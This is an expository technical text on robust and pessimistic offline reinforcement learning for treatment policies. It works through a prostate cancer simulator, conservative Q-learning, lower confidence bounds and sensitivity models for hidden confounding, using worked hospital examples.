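Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, used a simulator to learn a more flexible policy and to measure what it costs to make that policy robust. The simulator follows the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$ from day to day:

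$$\frac{dS}{d\tau}=r_S\,S\Big(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\Big),\qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau}=r_R\,R\Big(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\Big)$$

Here $u$ is 1 while the patient takes the drug and 0 during a pause, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support. The drug reduces this limit for sensitive cells by a fraction λ, which is 95%. Competition is measured by α, whose fitted value of 6 means that one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would. Both growth rates, $r_S$ and $r_R$, are proportional to a factor β, whose fitted value is 8.

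These values come from the PSA records of 32 patients, 17 from the trial and 15 from the group on continuous treatment. All 32 share the same α and β and differ only in how many cells of each type they start with. Xie and colleagues created new patients by picking one of the 32 at random and multiplying that patient's two starting cell counts by random factors.

The policy decides every 28 days whether to treat, based on the patient's past PSA readings and treatment. It must treat at the start and whenever PSA is at or above its starting level. Progression occurs when the tumour is at least 20% larger than at the start. The simulation stops after 65 months, so the highest possible score is 65 months.

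To train robust policies, Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of multipliers for α and β, which let α range from about 2 to 18. Each month, an adversary chooses the pair with probability ρ; otherwise the pair is picked at random. The adversary is a second neural network that takes the PSA readings as input and is trained to hasten progression. The radius ρ is therefore the expected share of months that the adversary controls, and is not comparable with the KL radius δ. Xie and colleagues trained policies at ρ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, then tested each finished policy by training a new adversary against it.

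The table gives average months without progression for 1,000 simulated patients. "Expected setting" means that α and β keep their fitted values.

| Test condition | Ordinary learned policy | Robust, trained at 0.1 | Robust, trained at 0.25 | Robust, trained at 0.5 | Pilot trial's rule | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected setting | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.77 | 48.45 | 29.58 | 15.81 |
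| ρ = 0 | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.31 | 53.07 | 19.04 | 16.11 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 44.20 | 51.20 | 51.06 | 50.88 | 19.13 | 16.04 |
| ρ = 0.25 | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.57 | 46.50 | 17.92 | 15.68 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 30.98 | 37.88 | 38.44 | 39.72 | 15.51 | 14.56 |
| ρ = 1 | 17.46 | 23.38 | 23.26 | 25.08 | 11.65 | 12.72 |

In the expected setting, the robust policies do 1.58 to 2.22 months worse than the ordinary one, a loss of 3% to 4%. At the radius it was trained for, each robust policy does 7.00 to 8.74 months better. If a hospital thinks that only the expected setting and the shifted one are possible, the robust policy has the better expected result when the chance of the shift is above a threshold, which ranges from 17.5% to 24% depending on the training radius.

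The training radius mattered much less than whether the policy was trained against shifts at all. At ρ = 0.25, the three robust policies were within 0.08 months of each other, and the amount they gave up in the expected setting did not rise steadily with the training radius.

Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if progression comes more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment. The ordinary policy harms 0.2% of patients in the expected setting, but 8.9% at ρ = 0 and 29.1% at ρ = 1. The robust policies never harm more than 1.7%, even with 32 pairs of multipliers not used in training. The pilot trial's rule harms 28.4% in the expected setting and 65.1% at ρ = 1.

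Under the adverse conditions at ρ = 1, the best robust policy achieves 25.08 months, while the trial's rule achieves only 11.65. A review committee could still reject the robust policy if it mistakenly compared those 25.08 months with the 29.58 that the trial's rule achieves in the expected setting.

These results come entirely from a simulator, and the shifts change only two of its parameters. They do not include, for example, a tumour that develops a new form of resistance. The large lead over the trial's rule also depends on counting growth during a pause as progression. If only growth under treatment counts, the trial's rule reaches 52.60 months, and a rule that withholds the drug whenever permitted reaches 53.79. Policies learned under that definition do no better than the withholding rule.

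The average shift is also favourable. The multipliers for α average more than 1, so sensitive cells usually hold resistant ones back more strongly than in the expected setting. Even continuous treatment does slightly better at ρ = 0. The robust policies benefit from this, reaching about 53 months, while the ordinary policy, tuned to one pair of values, falls to 45.74. The robust policies therefore lead by more than seven months before the adversary does anything, and by about the same at ρ = 0.25.

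Much of the gain may therefore come from practice with changing conditions rather than from preparation for the worst ones. Training on variation between patients alone was not enough to match the robust policies. An ordinary policy trained on a broad population, in which α and β differed between patients but stayed fixed over time, averaged 33.99 months on the 32 fitted patients at ρ = 0.25, while robust policies trained on the same population averaged 43.31 to 44.59. Xie and colleagues did not report a policy trained on random monthly changes without an adversary, which would have shown how much the adversary adds.

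### Errors in measurement

A policy can also fail because the readings it relies on are wrong. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding a random error of up to about 20% to each PSA reading. The ordinary policy's result fell from 50.35 months to 32.96, and the share of patients harmed rose from 0.2% to 14.4%. The result for the pilot trial's rule fell to 16.46 months, barely more than continuous treatment. A policy trained with such errors reached 44.49 months with them and 45.94 without them.

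Protection against measurement error thus loses 4.41 months when PSA readings are perfect, about twice the loss from protection against changed dynamics, and gains 11.53 months when they contain error. PSA readings always contain some error, so no real patient can get the 50.35 months that the ordinary policy achieves with perfect readings. It therefore seems wrong to treat the 4.41 months as a loss accepted to guard against something that might not happen.

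Xie and colleagues chose the size of the simulated PSA errors to match a published figure of about 19%, the smallest change between two readings that doctors can distinguish from normal variation. But in the simulation, more than a quarter of pairs of consecutive readings would differ by at least that much even if the tumour had not changed. The simulated errors are therefore probably larger than ordinary laboratory and biological variation, although PSA is an imperfect measure of tumour size for other reasons too.

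Training a policy against either measurement errors or changed dynamics gave partial protection against the other. With measurement errors, the policy trained against changed dynamics at ρ = 0.25 reached 38.65 months, 5.69 more than the ordinary policy. When the dynamics changed at ρ = 0.25, the policy trained on measurement errors reached 1.79 months more than the ordinary policy.

### Why a little robustness may cost little

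Blanchet and colleagues note that, at small radii, a KL worst case is close to a penalty on variance. This suggests why mild caution may sacrifice little benefit. Suppose a drug's effect is spread evenly across patients, from a loss of 10 days to a gain of 10. The ordinary policy treats everyone who gains. A cautious policy that subtracts one day from the drug's estimated effect withholds the drug from patients who would gain less than a day. They make up 5% of all patients and lose half a day each on average, so the average loss across all patients is 0.025 days. A policy that subtracts four days withholds the drug from 20% of patients, who lose two days each on average. The average loss across all patients is then 0.4 days, so subtracting four times as much causes sixteen times the loss.

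The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that moving a policy a distance $t$ away from the ordinary one lowers the average outcome by $kt^2/2$ and the SD by $ct$. The first loss depends on the square of $t$ because the average is at its peak under the ordinary policy, where small changes make almost no difference. With normal outcomes, the worst-case value is the mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times the SD, so the best distance is $t=c\sqrt{2\delta}/k$. This gives

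$$\text{fall in average}=\frac{c^2\delta}{k},\qquad \text{fall in SD}=\frac{c^2\sqrt{2\delta}}{k}$$

When δ is small, the average falls much less than the SD. By this argument, a little robustness lowers the average by only $c^2\delta/k$, but it raises the worst-case value at the radius it was designed for by exactly the same small amount.

The argument holds only if a policy can change gradually. It fails for a hospital that must choose one treatment for everyone, because the loss from using a robust policy jumps from zero to 0.10 as the radius passes 0.056.

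In the prostate cancer study, the gains were three to five times the losses, which is much better than the formula predicts. But the study measured the losses in the expected setting, which is not the centre of its uncertainty set. Comparing the robust policies with one another is a fairer test. Raising the training radius from 0.1 to 0.5 lost 0.38 months at ρ = 0 and gained 1.84 months at ρ = 0.5. With the 32 new pairs of multipliers, the same change lost 1.14 months and gained 1.18, which is closer to the prediction. Neither comparison is precise, because separate training runs of the same method sometimes differed by more than a month.

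In their warfarin study, Leung and colleagues found that robust training neither helped nor hurt much. They took the features of 3,306 real patients, simulated doses and outcomes, and trained dosing policies on the 1,983 patients under 70. They then tested the policies on the older patients and repeated the process 1,000 times.

| Radius | Ordinary policy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
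| Average outcome | 6.377 | 6.372 | 6.454 | 6.409 | 6.355 | 6.350 |
| 5th percentile | 4.058 | 4.054 | 4.244 | 4.112 | 4.085 | 4.092 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the outcome first rises with the radius and then falls as the policy becomes too conservative. But the best average is only 0.077 above the ordinary policy's, and each average has a standard error of about 0.045, so chance could explain the pattern. They leave the choice of radius to future work.

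The simulated outcome also changes linearly with the dose. Real warfarin can cause bleeding at too high a dose and fails to prevent clots at too low a dose, so the study cannot show how much benefit real patients would lose under a cautious dosing policy.

In a welfare-to-work experiment by Mandal, the robust policies did better even without a shift. Mandal simulated people like those in GAIN, a Californian programme that offered job-training services to people on welfare. The algorithms learned from 1,200 people in three counties and were tested in three others, where Mandal had reversed the influence of education. For a person of average age with two years more schooling than the county average, the services raise the chance of employment by 36 percentage points in Riverside, one of the original counties, but lower it by 17 points in Alameda, one of the new ones.

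One robust policy used a KL radius of 0.4. Another maximised the average result among the least favourable 30% of people, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). The CVaR policy did much better than the ordinary policy in new counties such as Alameda and Butte. Both robust policies beat the ordinary one even in the original counties, where nothing had shifted.

With unlimited data and a perfect search, the ordinary policy would have the highest average in the original counties. So the robust policies' advantage there must come from something else, perhaps less overfitting to a small sample.

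Mandal's uncertainty set also does not explain the success in the new counties. It covers only changes in the mix of people, whereas the experiment reversed much of the services' effect on people of the same kind. Offering the services to everyone, regardless of education, would still raise employment there by 1 to 3 percentage points. The CVaR policy may have done well in these counties because it relied less on education. If the shift had made education more important, the same caution could have made the policy worse, and the calculated worst-case value would not have shown this.

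## When is caution about thin data justified?

A hospital may have very few records of some treatments, even if it uses a policy on the same kinds of patients the policy learned from. Suppose that at hospital A, 280 of 400 patients recovered with standard care, and 8 of 10 similar patients recovered with a rare treatment. A common form of pessimism ranks treatments by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, so estimates based on less data are lowered more. For a recovery rate $p$ among $n$ patients, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

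| Treatment | Recovered | Rate | Standard error | Rate minus 1.96 standard errors | Average under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 280 of 400 | 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Rare treatment | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The lower bounds favour standard care, as they would with any multiple above 0.97. The last column, calculated with a Bayesian prior that treats every recovery rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, favours the rare treatment.

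The deduction for thin data shrinks as records accumulate, unlike the deduction for a changed setting. If 800 of 1,000 patients given the rare treatment had recovered, the lower bound on its recovery rate would be 0.78, and a pessimistic learner would choose it.

### Why the best of many rare treatments disappoints

Suppose the hospital has tried twenty rare treatments on ten patients each, and each treatment's true recovery rate is 50%. The chance that a given treatment shows eight or more recoveries is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is $1-(1-0.055)^{20}$, or about 68%. A hospital that picks the highest observed recovery rate will therefore usually replace standard care, which cures 70% of patients, with a treatment that cures 50%. If the hospital compares lower bounds instead, a rare treatment needs at least nine recoveries out of ten to beat standard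 care, and the chance that at least one of the twenty achieves this is about 19%.

The error in a treatment's estimated value averages zero if the treatment is chosen in advance, but not if it is chosen for its high estimate, because patients who happened to do well both raised the estimate and got the treatment chosen. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. Treatments with few records have the largest errors, so they are chosen too often. The sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients probably failed in this way.

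A Bayesian can be cautious without a penalty. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary patients to each treatment's records, one of whom recovers. With six imaginary patients, three of whom recover, the averages become 0.69 for the rare treatment and 0.70 for standard care, so the Bayesian keeps standard care too. The choice depends on what the hospital believed about rare treatments before it saw these ten patients. A record of eight recoveries in ten is weak evidence if most rare treatments are mediocre, but it deserves more trust if clinicians used this one because trials elsewhere had gone well.

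### Pessimistic value iteration

With a series of decisions, an error in the value of a later state also distorts the choice before it. Jin and colleagues handle this with pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last decision and works backwards. For each state $x$ and action $a$ at step $h$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat Q_h(x,a)=\hat r_h(x,a)+\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(x')\mid x,a\big]-\Gamma_h(x,a)$$

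The first term is the estimated immediate reward, and the second is the estimated average value of the next state $x'$. The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must be large enough to cover the error in these two terms for all states, actions and steps at once, with a probability such as 95%. The algorithm clips the result to the possible range. In each state, it then picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, saves that highest $\hat Q_h$ as the state's value $\hat V_h(x)$, and moves to the step before.

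In a model with finitely many states and actions, the penalty for an action in a given state is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the data include that action in that state. Algorithms that learn by experimenting often add a bonus of the same form so that they try unfamiliar actions. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts it because it learns only from existing data and can't test those actions.

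Suppose patients get a standard or a high dose of a drug on day 1. Patients who improve go on to recover, and those who worsen either continue the drug or switch to a rescue treatment on day 2. 400 patients got the standard dose, and 70% of them improved. Another 25 got the high dose, and 80% of them improved. The other 125 patients worsened. The penalty is $1/\sqrt n$, which is at least two standard errors for a yes/no outcome.

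| Decision | Option | Patients | Estimate | Penalty | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, if worse | continue | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Day 2, if worse | rescue | 25 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Day 1 | standard dose | 400 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Day 1 | high dose | 25 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The day 1 estimates use the penalised value of the better day 2 option. For the standard dose, this gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.82. The algorithm chooses the standard dose and then continues the drug. Without penalties, it would choose the high dose and the rescue treatment, with an estimated recovery rate of 0.91. The chosen plan's ordinary estimate is 0.85, so the penalties lower its reported value by 0.08. Over a longer treatment, more penalties add up, and a good policy's reported value can fall far below its true value.

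### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is impractical when a state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a penalty to the loss function that trains a neural network to predict values. The network's prediction $Q(s,a)$ minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

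The second part is the usual loss, which pulls each prediction towards a target $y$, the recorded reward plus the current estimate of later rewards. In the first part, the logarithm is close to the highest value of any action in that state, so minimising it pushes down the values of whichever actions look best. The term after it pushes up the values of the actions clinicians took, whose recorded frequencies are $\hat\pi_\beta$. Actions that look good but rarely appear in the data therefore end up with lower values, and α sets how much lower.

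For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a)=\bar y(a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{p(a)}{f(a)}-1\Big)$$

where $\bar y(a)$ is the average outcome under action $a$, $f(a)$ is its share of the records and $p(a)$ is $e^{Q(a)}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. The rare treatment makes up 2.4% of hospital A's 410 records. With α at 0.01, its value falls from 0.80 to about 0.61, while that of standard care rises very slightly, from 0.700 to 0.705. Any α above 0.005 makes the algorithm choose standard care.

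This formula depends on the treatment's share of the records but not on the total number of records. If the hospital had a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, the rare treatment would have cured 800 of 1,000 patients and would clearly be better. Conservative Q-learning with the same α would still choose standard care, but the lower confidence bound would switch to the rare treatment. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, so an analyst who leaves α unchanged will be more cautious than the data justify.

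With a large enough α, conservative Q-learning guarantees that the policy's average predicted value in each recorded state is at or below its true value. Individual actions can still have predicted values that are too high, as standard care does here. An earlier version of the loss, without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, lowers every action's value but gives a looser bound. In simulated control tasks, conservative Q-learning often learned policies with two to five times the final score of earlier methods.

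### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the true value $\mu_i$ of every treatment $i$ lies within $b_i$ of its estimate $\hat\mu_i$, and the hospital picks the treatment $j$ with the highest lower bound. Then for any other treatment $i$,

$$\mu_j\ \ge\ \hat\mu_j-b_j\ \ge\ \hat\mu_i-b_i\ \ge\ \mu_i-2b_i$$

So the chosen treatment is at most $2b_i$ worse than treatment $i$. This bound doesn't depend on $b_j$, so it holds however uncertain the other estimates are. At hospital A, the loss is at most 2 × 0.045 = 0.09 if standard care is really the best treatment, but it could be as large as 0.50 if the rare treatment is the best.

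Jin and colleagues prove the same for a series of decisions. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the average total penalty that patients would accumulate under the best policy. In the two-day example, this limit is about 0.16 if the best plan is the standard dose followed by continuing the drug, and about 0.48 if it is the high dose followed by rescue. Pessimism therefore yields a policy at least nearly as good as any that the data cover well, but it offers little assurance of finding a better policy that clinicians rarely followed.

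This is still a large improvement on older theory, which required the data to cover every policy. In *A Tutorial*, Che (2025) describes that condition as hard to satisfy and lists cases in which covering a single good policy is enough, such as a linear model of rewards and transitions with records of whole treatment courses. But covering one policy is not enough if the analyst knows only that the model can represent that policy's values, because some such problems require an impractical amount of data with any algorithm.

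If the records never contain the actions a policy would take, no penalty helps. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The paper advises analysts with poor coverage to report intervals for a policy's value and postpone using the policy until they have more data.

### Is pessimism better than optimism?

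Jin and colleagues call pessimism *minimax optimal*, up to factors that depend on the size of the model and the number of decisions. This means no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller loss in the hardest problem of a given class. However, *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that much less cautious rules can meet the same kind of standard.

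They study a single choice among $k$ treatments and rank each by

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records for treatment $i$. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the *greedy* rule of picking the highest average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours treatments with few records. For a fixed number of records per treatment, all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends mainly on the treatment with the fewest records, and none of the rules can make up for that.

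The rules perform differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good treatment has many records. Optimism does well if clinicians have thoroughly tried the bad treatments and neglected the good ones, since it then picks a neglected one. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there are problems where its regret exceeds that of another minimax optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

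In simulations with 100 options, pessimism performed best of the three rules when the data came mostly from the best or tenth-best option, while optimism performed best when the data contained very few trials of the good options. With two options, pessimism and optimism each performed best half the time. As the number of options grew, pessimism became the best rule in nearly all of the simulated problems.

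A bound from the same work shows why the number of rare treatments matters. If one treatment, chosen at random, has unlimited records and the others have one each, pessimism has a smaller regret bound than optimism with probability at least $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the number of treatments. This probability is only 50% for standard care and one rare treatment, but about 95% for standard care and twenty rare treatments. Xiao and colleagues say that the same argument applies to the greedy rule. The work therefore gives the hospital with twenty rare treatments a general reason to prefer pessimism, but gives none to the hospital with only one.

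Doctors tend to repeat what seems to work, so familiar treatments are not usually familiar by chance, which further favours pessimism. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this precise by considering only problems in which the best action makes up at least a certain share of the data. If that minimum share is half or less, the lower confidence bound rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism in a related way, by dividing a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value. Pessimism keeps this ratio small in every problem, while the greedy and optimistic rules do not.

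Both arguments assume that a rule should do especially well where the best treatment is already familiar. That seems reasonable for mature areas of medicine, but it is a poor assumption for a disease whose standard treatment was adopted before anything better existed.

### Learning without a penalty

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that penalising uncertainty is the wrong way to limit regret, which is how much better the best treatment is than the chosen one. A penalty counts only the possibility that an uncertain treatment is worse than it looks, when it may also be much better. They fix the data and, given what the hospital now believes, find the level of regret that a choice will not exceed with a probability such as 90%. Under a uniform prior, this level is about 0.20 for keeping standard care at hospital A and about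 0.12 for adopting the rare treatment.

Petrik and colleagues construct an example in which a cautious rule rejects treatments that are probably better. The rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each treatment's expected value and picks the treatment with the highest result. One treatment has a known value. The others have higher expected values, but each is uncertain by just enough for the penalty to cancel its advantage, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of the known treatment. With one alternative and a penalty of 1.96 standard deviations, the rule rejects the alternative even though it is better with a probability of 97.5%. They prove that in examples of this kind, a large enough penalty always gives more regret than the greedy rule, which picks the treatment with the highest expected value.

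Petrik and colleagues also propose an algorithm that directly minimises an upper bound on regret. It can choose between treatments at random, which limits the possible regret much as dividing patients does under minimax regret. In simulations with up to 100 options, the algorithm generally had the lowest regret, and the greedy rule also clearly beat an existing lower-bound method. That method's penalty was severe, at about 7.6 standard deviations with five independent options and 24 with fifty. But they tried other penalties and found none that beat the greedy rule.

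The algorithms in these simulations were given the prior from which the true values came, which a hospital does not have. If a hospital applied a uniform prior to the twenty treatments that each work half the time, it would adopt a bad one 68% of the time, as often as if it ranked them by recovery rate. A penalty gives some protection against such a prior but also leads the hospital to reject some good treatments.

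The two sides also have different goals. Petrik and colleagues accept that lower bounds suit someone who wants a high outcome with near certainty. At hospital A, standard care has a 90% probability of reaching a recovery rate of at least 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the rare treatment. A hospital that cares most about this lower bound should keep standard care, but one that counts missed recoveries as heavily as added deaths has a reason to adopt the rare treatment.

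### Which estimates need a penalty?

An analyst can be partly pessimistic by penalising only the estimates that rest on few data. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) developed such a method for deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. The device recorded the patient's brain signals every second but a score for slowness of movement only every two minutes, so there were plenty of data on how the signals change but few on how well the patient was doing.

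The method estimates the movement score from the signals and the stimulation, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and uses the result to fill in missing scores. An ordinary learning algorithm then learns a policy from all the records without further penalties. The method's guarantee requires the scored records to cover the best policy, and all the records together to cover every policy.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a simulator to one patient's data and used it to generate 160 scored and 19,200 unscored records. The policy chose between a high and a low stimulation strength. The table gives total rewards averaged over 200 repetitions, and higher (less negative) values are better.

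| How the method handled the missing scores | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Estimated them, no penalty | −1166 |
| Estimated them with a penalty | −1124 |
| Estimated them with a penalty, then also penalised long-term values | −1142 |
| Replaced them with the lowest estimated score | −1205 |

Some caution helped, but more caution removed part of the gain. A method that ignored the unscored records scored −1198, which was better than the most cautious method. The methods in the second and third rows also estimate uncertainty differently, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of caution. The simulated records also suited the new method, because the two strengths were assigned at random and both were well covered. In another simulation, full pessimism did better when the unscored records came from a nearly optimal policy and therefore contained few alternatives.

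*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related weakness in conservative Q-learning. On two simulated robot tasks, the method's performance fell as random behaviour replaced expert behaviour in the data. Its penalty pulls the policy towards whatever actions the data contain, including bad ones. But data with less expert behaviour also contain less to learn from, so the penalty may not explain the whole decline.

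Findings like these have led several groups to make pessimism as mild as possible. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that, for a policy that must work in new situations, the amount of pessimism matters less than how it varies across situations. Suppose a drug works equally well on weekdays and at weekends, but doctors at hospital A rarely started it at weekends. A penalty for thin data then lowers the drug's estimated value only at weekends, and the learned policy may withhold it then for no medical reason. Even a much larger penalty would leave the policy unchanged if it were the same every day.

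They tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. A neural network learned from values for four positions of the arm, a quarter-turn apart, and then had to work at any angle. In one version, but not the other, the deductions were the same for equivalent situations at all four positions. The table gives average scores in new positions, out of a maximum of about 1.

| Largest deduction | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
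|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for equivalent situations | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different for equivalent situations | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Deducting ten times the highest possible score did not lower the result when the deduction was consistent, but an inconsistent deduction of only 1 did. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that, for very wide neural networks and under strict conditions, heavy but consistent pessimism can allow perfect generalisation where milder, inconsistent pessimism fails.

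One remedy is to train the policy to give the same answer in situations known to be equivalent. When the training data were of mixed quality and came from one position, this raised the score in new positions from 0.34 to 0.96. Adding rotated copies of the data instead gave a score of 0.68. The evidence comes from a single simulated task in which the researchers knew exactly which situations were equivalent. Doctors seldom know this about patients, although they could treat some differences, such as the day of the week, as irrelevant.

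### Good policies from wrong outcomes

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic algorithms on benchmark data after deliberately setting every reward to zero or reversing its sign. On many datasets, the algorithms still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely. Pessimism pushes a policy to stay close to recorded behaviour, and in many benchmarks the recorded behaviour that a policy can sustain for a long time is already good.

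Hospital A's records show how this can happen. If someone swaps recoveries and failures, standard care appears to cure 120 of 400 patients and the rare treatment two of ten. The lower bounds are 0.26 and −0.05, so pessimism chooses standard care, as it did with the correct outcomes. Pessimism with a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ also chooses standard care when every outcome is set to zero. The greedy rule picks the rare treatment with the correct outcomes but standard care with the swapped ones.

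A high benchmark score is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned which actions lead to good outcomes, because it may have learned mainly which actions are common in its training data. Researchers can retrain the algorithm with zero or reversed rewards to see how far the score falls. The same check would be useful for a medical policy that scores about as well as the doctors it learned from. Staying close to their practice is safe if that practice is good, but it also preserves any mistakes that most of those doctors make.

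### Caution keeps the records thin

All these methods assume that learning stops when the policy goes into use. If the hospital can keep learning, a pessimistic policy also prevents it from gathering more evidence on the rare treatment. The policy gives every new patient standard care, so the treatment's record stays at eight out of ten and its lower bound never rises.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies algorithms that start from old records and choose treatments for new patients one at a time. It finds that the regret of the lower-bound rule depends entirely on the quality of the old data. The proof uses a case in which the best treatment has the fewest records and the others give perfectly predictable results. The optimistic rule gathers the missing data, but the first patients bear the risk that the treatment is bad.

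A small trial at hospital A could settle the disagreement. If the hospital gave the rare treatment to twenty more patients and sixteen recovered, the total would be 24 recoveries in 30 patients. The treatment's lower bound would then be 0.657, just above standard care's 0.655, so the hospital would choose it under pessimism too.

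## What if doctors chose treatments for reasons the records do not show?

More records reduce the deduction for thin data but not the error from hidden confounding, because the doctors in the new records choose treatments for the same unrecorded reasons.

Suppose hospital A has 200 patients whose records look identical. Doctors can see that 100 are frail and 100 are sturdy, but they do not record it. A drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 60% among the frail and from 80% to 90% among the sturdy. The doctors give it to 80 frail patients and 20 sturdy ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 66 survive, compared with 74 of the 100 untreated, so the drug seems to lower survival by 8 points.

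A second drug lowers survival by 10 percentage points among both sturdy and frail patients. Doctors give it only to patients who look able to tolerate it, 80 of them sturdy and 20 frail. Survival is 64% among treated patients and 56% among untreated patients, so the harmful drug appears to raise survival by 8 points.

The percentages would be the same with 200,000 such patients. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated control tasks, where adding good-quality data did not help and conservative Q-learning did not correct the error.

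Hormone therapy after menopause is a well-known example. Kallus and Zhou (2018) recount in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, suggested that women on hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The study's randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was more common in that group. One explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

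### Putting a limit on hidden reasons

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly unrecorded reasons can affect the choice of treatment. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients with recorded features $x$ who got the treatment, and let $e(x,u)$ be the probability for a patient who also has the unrecorded feature $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

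The numerator is the patient's own odds of treatment, and the denominator is the odds for everyone with the same record. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. At hospital A, half of the patients got the first drug, so the overall odds were 1. The odds were 4 for frail patients and 1/4 for sturdy ones, so the model holds with a Γ of 4. The odds for two patients with the same record can differ by a factor of up to Γ², which is 16 here. An older model by Rosenbaum limits the ratio between two such patients' odds, so a Γ chosen for one model does not carry over to the other.

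Nobody knows how the 100 untreated patients would have fared on the first drug. Because half of the patients were treated, the model allows the untreated patients' death rate on the drug to be anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ times the rate among the treated. The treated patients' death rate was 34%, so with a Γ of 1.5, the rate for the untreated could be anywhere from 23% to 51%. Averaging the two groups gives survival of 57.5% to 71.7% if everyone gets the drug.

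| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does | Effect of the drug, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 74% | −8 |
| 1.2 | 62.6–68.8% | 71.4–76.2% | −13.6 to −2.6 |
| 1.5 | 57.5–71.7% | 67.5–78.3% | −20.8 to +4.2 |
| 2 | 49.5–74.5% | 61.0–80.5% | −31.0 to +13.5 |
| 4 | 41.3–78.8% | 46.3–83.8% | −42.5 to +32.5 |

The conclusion that the drug does harm holds for Γ up to about 1.31. The range first includes the true effect, a gain of 10 points, at a Γ of about 1.80. These ranges ignore sampling error, so having more records would not narrow them.

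The range at a Γ of 4 is much wider than the actual error of 18 points because the model limits only how strongly hidden reasons affect the choice of treatment. Their effect on survival can be as large as the data allow, whereas the actual effect of frailty was 30 points.

### A policy that must beat current care

Kallus and Zhou use this model to learn policies. If a patient's importance weight calculated from the records is $w$, the correct weight may differ because of hidden confounding, but it lies between $1+(w-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(w-1)$. When $\Gamma$ is 2, the correct value for a weight of 2 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, and for a weight of 20 anywhere from 10.5 to 39. Rare treatments have the widest ranges because their weights are larger.

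For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the patient weights that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline, usually current care. It sorts patients by how much they count against the policy, then gives the highest possible weights to those above a cut-off and the lowest to the rest. It rescales the weights within each treatment group because only their relative sizes matter. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the worst-case loss and repeats the process.

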